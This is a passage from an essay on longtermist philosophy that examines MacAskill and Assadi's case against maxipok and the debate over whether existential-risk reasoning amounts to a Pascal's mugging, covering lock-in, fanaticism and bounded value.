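MacAskill and Assadi argue against a precise version of maxipok, which holds that in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any act close to the best overall is also close to the best in existential impact. This would be true if nearly all futures fell into two clusters, one almost worthless and one very good, and nobody could move a future outside both. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three defences of it.

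### Why futures might fall into two clusters

One defence is that civilisations might converge, as Bostrom suggested, so that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi consider a possible counterexample, an immortal dictator who holds all the power. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

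A subtler version of this defence is that very rich people eventually run out of things they want for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good could determine how they spend most of their money. But some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, have no obvious limit, and people with moral aims may have the wrong ones, like building endless temples to a god. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, replied that people who want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they share evidence. That seems possible, but they could agree on a mistake, and the dictator might not join them.

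Dichotomy might also hold if value had a low upper limit that almost any surviving civilisation would approach. The idea has some appeal, since few people would give up a guaranteed future of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people for a 0.1% chance of a still better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. However, the limit must be well above the value of the present world, or survival would add little.

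Suffering also seems to have no matching limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as a future can get, but misery could fill every reachable system, then even a 1 in 10²² chance of the worst future could make human survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this would have reason to welcome extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends. The same commenter doubted that vast numbers of people would live miserable lives if they could end them. But victims of a cruel regime might not be able to, and even a minute chance of such a regime would be enough for the argument to hold.

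The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than the others that any future without it is nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean more than a thousand times better. In its favour, they cite Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. They also mention a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That ratio is far below a thousand, and they remain agnostic.

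Even a thousandfold difference would not produce two clusters if different groups divided space among themselves. Suppose a group that makes the best use of resources controls 30% of them, and the other groups produce almost nothing of value. The future then achieves 30% of its potential. If survival is nearly certain, raising the first group's share to 31% is worth over three times as much as reducing existential risk by one percentage point, because the risk reduction only protects a future that achieves 30% of its potential.

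The same commenter thought that division could support Dichotomy. If thousands of groups settled space, their differences would average out, and the total value would be hard to influence except by preventing extinction before they left. This is right if the groups' values are independent. A moral idea or law that they all took from Earth would still shift the average.

### Whether smaller changes can last

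Maxipok could still be a good rule if the effects of everything short of existential catastrophe eventually faded. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would instead support a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. Preventing an AI takeover would then lose its priority, because the AI systems would carry on a civilisation of their own, as Barnett argues.

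They also expect some changes to last. They consider lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely to leave, at least as likely as extinction this century. One route is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. People could order an AGI to enforce a constitution. Unlike a human official, it could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the original version. Another route is space settlement. The distances between stars may make it much easier to defend a star system than to conquer one, so the first division of territory could last indefinitely.

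Earlier events could matter by influencing these later ones. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, and acquire AGI before those ran out.

The forum commenter who made the point about division also doubted that AGI would preserve its values so well, since new evidence could change its aims or its understanding of the concepts behind them. Even a regime with only a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each century would almost certainly not last the ten million centuries in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate. Permanent lock-in therefore has to be about as reliable as the lasting safety that would end the time of perils. But a regime that lasted only a million centuries would still affect a tenth of that future.

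### What a defender of maxipok can answer

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the forum summary, objected to its description of maxipok as "false". He argued that a heuristic is neither true nor false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. He thinks the authors refute the stronger claim that nearly all impartial altruists should adopt maxipok as their guiding principle. He has argued against that claim himself.

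This fits Bostrom's description of a rule of thumb, although he also calls existential risk "a dominant consideration", which invites the stronger reading. Cotton-Barratt adds that showing better acts exist is not enough to replace a heuristic, because people also need a practical way to find them. Maxipok can also be hard to apply. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's newsletter version of the summary, complained that nobody knows whether slowing or pressing ahead with AI development would lower the risk. But predicting the effects of a trajectory change over millions of years is probably no easier.

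Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspects that most lock-ins that take humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes. He admits exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom warns that global surveillance strong enough to stop every dangerous group could bring permanent stagnation or flawed realisation under a repressive regime. Suppose the 5% loss in the world government example is really a 5% chance that the government ruins the future completely. The expected value is still 0.95, but the government now replaces a 1% existential risk with a 5% one, so someone following maxipok would reject it. The example counts against maxipok only if the loss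 is small and certain. Some losses surely are, but for authoritarian rule a small chance of complete ruin seems at least as plausible.

Another commenter argued that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. This advantage holds when the threat is extinction but largely disappears when it is flawed realisation, because governments can't agree to avoid a badly flawed future without some agreement about what would make it bad.

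In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi write that their argument does not make reducing existential risk less valuable "in absolute terms". They want altruists to work on a wider set of "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Removing the 1% risk from biological weapons without an authoritarian government would be worth about ten times that threshold.

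## Why critics called the argument Pascalian, and the replies

Anyone who ranks acts by expected value must consider a one-in-100-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives exactly as good as saving 100 million lives for certain. Many readers balk at this, and some compare Bostrom's calculation with Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs anything they would give up on Earth.

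### Pascal's mugging

One can answer Pascal's wager by rejecting infinite values, but Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Pascal's Mugging* that very large finite numbers cause the same trouble. In his example, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger.

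Giving the threat a low probability does not defeat the mugger under a common formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis becomes less probable only as the shortest computer program that describes it becomes longer. A short program can describe an enormous number, so the mugger can add victims much faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution and asked his readers for one. He worried that an AI built to follow such rules would have no instinct to dismiss the mugger.

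In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for the wallet anyway and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the wallet's contents. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers the probability because he doubts the man has that much money.

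The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite number of happy days by magic. Pascal puts the chance that he would deliver on any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so the expected gain in happy days is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

and Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake, if he makes one, is to name a single probability for every possible promise before he hears how large the promise is.

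Bostrom published this dialogue four years before the 2013 calculation, so he knew the difficulty well. Yet in footnote 10 of the 2013 paper, he mentions "extremely small chances" only to set the issue aside. One difference between the two cases is that the mugger can promise whatever number he needs, while Bostrom derives his 10⁵² lives from estimates about stars and computers.

### Three different probabilities

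People who argue about whether existential risk work is a Pascal's mugging often have different probabilities in mind. The expected number of lives an act gains is

chance of making the difference × probability that the future is enormous × lives in that future

Baseline risk, the probability of the catastrophe if one does nothing, only limits how large the reduction can be, since nobody can cut a 10% risk by more than ten percentage points. It is not a factor in this product. Bostrom reports a 10–20% risk for this century and cites an informal poll of mainly academic experts, whose median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. He also cites the British government's Stern Review on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century.

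The figures 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰ in the 2013 paper are chances of preventing an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose them to show how small a chance would be enough, and he does not claim that any particular act achieves them. The 1% he gives to his highest estimate is the probability that the future is enormous.

Most of the critics below focus on the chance that an action makes the difference. One commenter in a forum debate about longtermism worried instead about the probability that the future is enormous, and pointed out that a high baseline risk makes this objection stronger. Thorstad's constant-risk model has the same implication, because in it a dangerous world has a short future.

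### A pint of beer and a guide to policy

In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story, if the plague is real, one in a million. With Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of future lives, the pint is worth

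10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out later anyway. This cuts the value to 0.1 lives, which the mugger calls 200 days of life, although a tenth of the 20,000-day life he assumes is 2,000 days. Pascal gives in because even 0.1 lives for £2 is roughly 200 times better than bed nets at $5,000 a life.

Pascal could have refused the mugger if he had thought an enormous future was improbable enough. On Thorstad's model, with a constant existential risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only about five billion more lives. Paying for the pint would then save an expected five millionths of a life, about a hundredth of what the same money would save if spent on bed nets. But a mugger with a slightly more plausible story could still persuade him.

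Balfour's mugger then warns that every action is a mugging. Driving to one shop might cause a collision with a diplomat about to conclude a peace treaty. Shopping at the other might help keep it open until its fierce orange branding puts some future leader in a rash mood. Pascal hopes that such stories balance out, but the mugger replies that they would have to balance exactly.

The mugger is right that they probably do not. But a shopper who has no idea which route is safer should expect the same risk from both, and can choose based on the groceries. The problem is more serious for someone with slight evidence that one route is safer, because even a minute difference in risk, multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives, outweighs everything else about the choice.

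In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström wrote that he would be "extremely uneasy" if politicians came to regard Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point as "a guide to policy worth taking literally". A government that took it literally could sacrifice tens of millions of people for a reduction in risk too small to measure.

Bostrom partly answers this in his 2013 paper, where he warns that people could use speculative talk of risk to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, which could easily increase existential risk. This is a good reason not to act on a rough calculation, but it still relies on expected value theory, so it would not stop a leader who sincerely believed that the sacrifice made extinction less likely.

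### Matthews and the wizard

In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, August 2015), the journalist Dylan Matthews reported on a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He wrote that several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with the danger from AI. When he pressed them, they commonly answered that even a minute chance of reducing the danger was enough, because 10⁵² future people were at stake.

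Matthews replied that one could "defend just about anything" this way. He imagined a wizard who says humans will go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell, and argued that anyone who accepts the attendees' reasoning should pay. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) later reproduced the passage.

Matthews also objected that the probabilities were made up. A $1,000 gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, might lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, saving an expected 10³⁵ lives, or by a number with nearly fifty more zeros after the decimal point, saving far less than one. He had no faith that anyone could tell which figure was right.

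Scott Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that the smaller number, which he read as 10⁻⁶⁶, is never a sane estimate of anything. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and a terrorist bomb blows him up. The researcher has also just won the lottery twice in a row, and that year's presidential election is a tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Alexander put the chance of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the chance that Matthews was willing to consider for the donation.

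This reply addresses the size of the number but leaves the wizard objection unanswered. If 10⁻⁶⁶ is too low an estimate of the chance that a donation works, it is probably too low for the wizard's spell as well, and with 10⁵² lives at stake, a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance is enough to make the spell well worth buying. Alexander agrees that the Pascalian argument is shaky and says that people who work on AI risk seldom rely on it.

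Ryan Carey, who also replied to Matthews in 2015, thought Matthews had mistaken uncertainty for scepticism. Carey argued that someone who is unsure whether powerful AI is coming, or whether research could make it safer, should put those probabilities nearer 50% than 10⁻⁵⁰. That seems right for the field as a whole, but a single $1,000 gift has a much smaller effect, and Carey's argument does not include an estimate of it.

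In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews writes that he now thinks it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss AI in 2015. He blames his distrust of anything that sounded like futurism and his assumption that mainstream institutions would have noticed a real danger. He also notes that several people he met at the conference went on to do very influential work, which is some evidence that individuals can make a difference. He retracts his dismissal of AI, but not his objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by 10⁵².

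### How small are the chances?

Robert Wiblin, a speaker at the same conference, argued in 2015 that most people who work on AI safety think their chances of affecting the outcome are "entirely macroscopic". He set out what such a person might believe. There is a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that the safety problem can be solved with more and earlier work, and a team of five would raise the odds of solving it by a hundredth of that 30%. The team's chance of making the difference is

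0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0003

which is about 1 in 17,000 for each member. If success saved all eight billion people now alive, each member's work would be worth some 480,000 lives without counting any future generations.

Wiblin granted that these numbers might be far too optimistic. He also assumed that five people would add 20% to the world's effort, so someone who joins a larger field should expect to add less. A reader replied that the charge of Pascal's mugging still applied to Bostrom's calculation, which a New Yorker profile had recently repeated. Both can be right, because Wiblin was defending the work and the reader was criticizing one argument for it.

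Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposed that nobody should raise the Pascalian worry about chances of one in a million or more. Most of us think it sensible for people to vote in large elections, and for airline pilots to train for engine failures that cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. We also think it sensible for astronomers to watch for asteroids whose chance of wiping out humanity is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

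These cases differ from existential risk. Airlines run millions of flights a year, so a precaution that rarely matters on any one flight will almost certainly save lives in the long run. But humanity has only one future, and most people who have a one-in-a-million chance of protecting it will make no difference. The asteroid example is closer because it also concerns a single planet. Lewis allows that something different might apply at 10⁻⁶⁰, but that exception does not cover the far larger figures in Bostrom's sums, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰.

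A commenter on Lewis's post suggested that the source of a probability matters more than its size. If good astronomical models gave a new telescope a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, we should take the number at face value. On this view, a Pascalian probability is one that somebody has more or less made up and that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Defenders of AI safety also reply that the risk of an AI catastrophe is high. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains why this reply is not enough. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The baseline risk is 50%, but the chance that handing over your wallet would change the result is negligible, so you would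 rightly refuse.

Thornley nonetheless thinks that an individual's chance of making a difference in AI safety is high enough, because almost everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, since billions of other people are equally close and many of them want something else. A commenter added that work meant to avert a catastrophe can also cause one, and Thornley agreed that both chances count. The value of the work depends on the difference between them, which may be much smaller than either.

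### Discounting shaky estimates

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities, argued in 2011 that donors should combine a rough estimate with what they already know about how much good charities usually do, and give the estimate less weight the rougher it is. He argued that they should not take a rough estimate literally even if it is unbiased.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a forum reply to Karnofsky, illustrates Karnofsky's point with a charity that invents "metawidgets". Before any study, there is a 49.99% chance that a donation achieves nothing, a 50% chance that it returns 1 unit of good, and a 0.01% chance that it returns 100, so the expected return is 0.51. A study then reports a return of 100. Such studies are right half the time and otherwise give one of the three answers at random, so this report is four times as likely if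 the return really is 100 as if it is not. The expected return rises only to about 0.54.

The reply's main objection is that Karnofsky's method defeats the case for existential risk charities only if one is almost certain beforehand that no charity could be so effective. In one of his models, the starting assumptions make the claimed result about 10²² times less likely than an ordinary one. The reply gives asteroid tracking as a counterexample. For about $100 million, astronomers ruled out an imminent impact of the size that killed the dinosaurs. Such an impact has about a one-in-a-million chance of happening per century, so each $10,000 saved, in expectation, about one living person and a ten-billionth of humanity's future.

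Foreign aid would save about ten people for the same $10,000, by the reply's estimate. The tracking was therefore competitive with aid if the whole future matters about ten times as much as everyone alive today. Bostrom's figures far exceed that ratio, but the future in Thorstad's model is too short to reach it.

Karnofsky answered that he had never thought his method ruled out existential risk charity in general, only a charity that relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong case for its own effectiveness. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky also opposed arguing from tiny probabilities, partly because better chances of reducing the risk were available. So Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, and Karnofsky, who wanted to discount shaky estimates, agreed that a charity needs evidence that its work will help. A later forum post, *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, similarly argues that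 speculative projects predictably do less good than they seem to promise, but that this is no reason to dismiss all work on existential risk.

### The paradox that remains

Better evidence can show that a chance is larger than it looked, but it does not settle how to act when the chance really is 10⁻²⁰. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Total utilitarians who maximise expected value have to accept it, because they set no upper limit on the value of additional good lives.

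Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that rejecting fanaticism also has serious problems, even though fanaticism can seem absurd. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by a tenth of a percent.

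| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but if you accept them all you will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fanatic, who accepts every trade, must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, which leads back to Pascal's original wager. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives a secular example. You can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives.

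A fanatic would choose to fund the research even over saving 10⁵² lives for certain. This need not count against preventing extinction, since humanity must survive to do research, but Bostrom's finite estimates would no longer determine which option is better.

Wilkinson admits that he finds fanaticism counterintuitive, but he defends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

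Those who reject fanaticism can refuse one of the devil's trades. The simplest justification is that value is bounded, so beyond some point more happy years or lives add almost nothing. Suppose no future can be worth more than a trillion lives. Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ cut in risk is then worth at most a hundred-millionth of a life, while Wiblin's 1 in 17,000 chance could still be worth about 60 million lives. Such a limit would justify refusing the mugger and still leave a strong case for reducing existential risk.

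However, it is hard to say where the limit should be. Beckstead and Thomas also point out that if distant galaxies already contain enough happy people to bring the universe close to the limit, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people on Earth would have only trivial value. Whether it was worth helping them would depend on events that nobody here can observe or affect.

Another way to refuse is to ignore any probability below a threshold. But ten years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so a person might end up ignoring even a 50% chance of those ten years. Similarly, Lewis estimates that failing to look both ways before crossing the road adds a risk of serious injury of about eight in a million each time. A person might dismiss that risk at each crossing, but anyone who never looked would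 run a much larger risk over a lifetime.

The remaining option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. One can then say that every trade is an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first. But someone with such preferences might pay a little for each of the 50,000 trades, then pay again to get the first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity.

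Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, responds to their paradox by denying that we always need a formal theory. He considers decision theory a tool that people can stop using when it gives bad results, since they did without it for most of history. Most people would probably deal with the mugger this way. But anyone who stops using decision theory when values are huge cannot then use it to show that a 10⁻²⁰ cut in risk is worth more than a billion lives.
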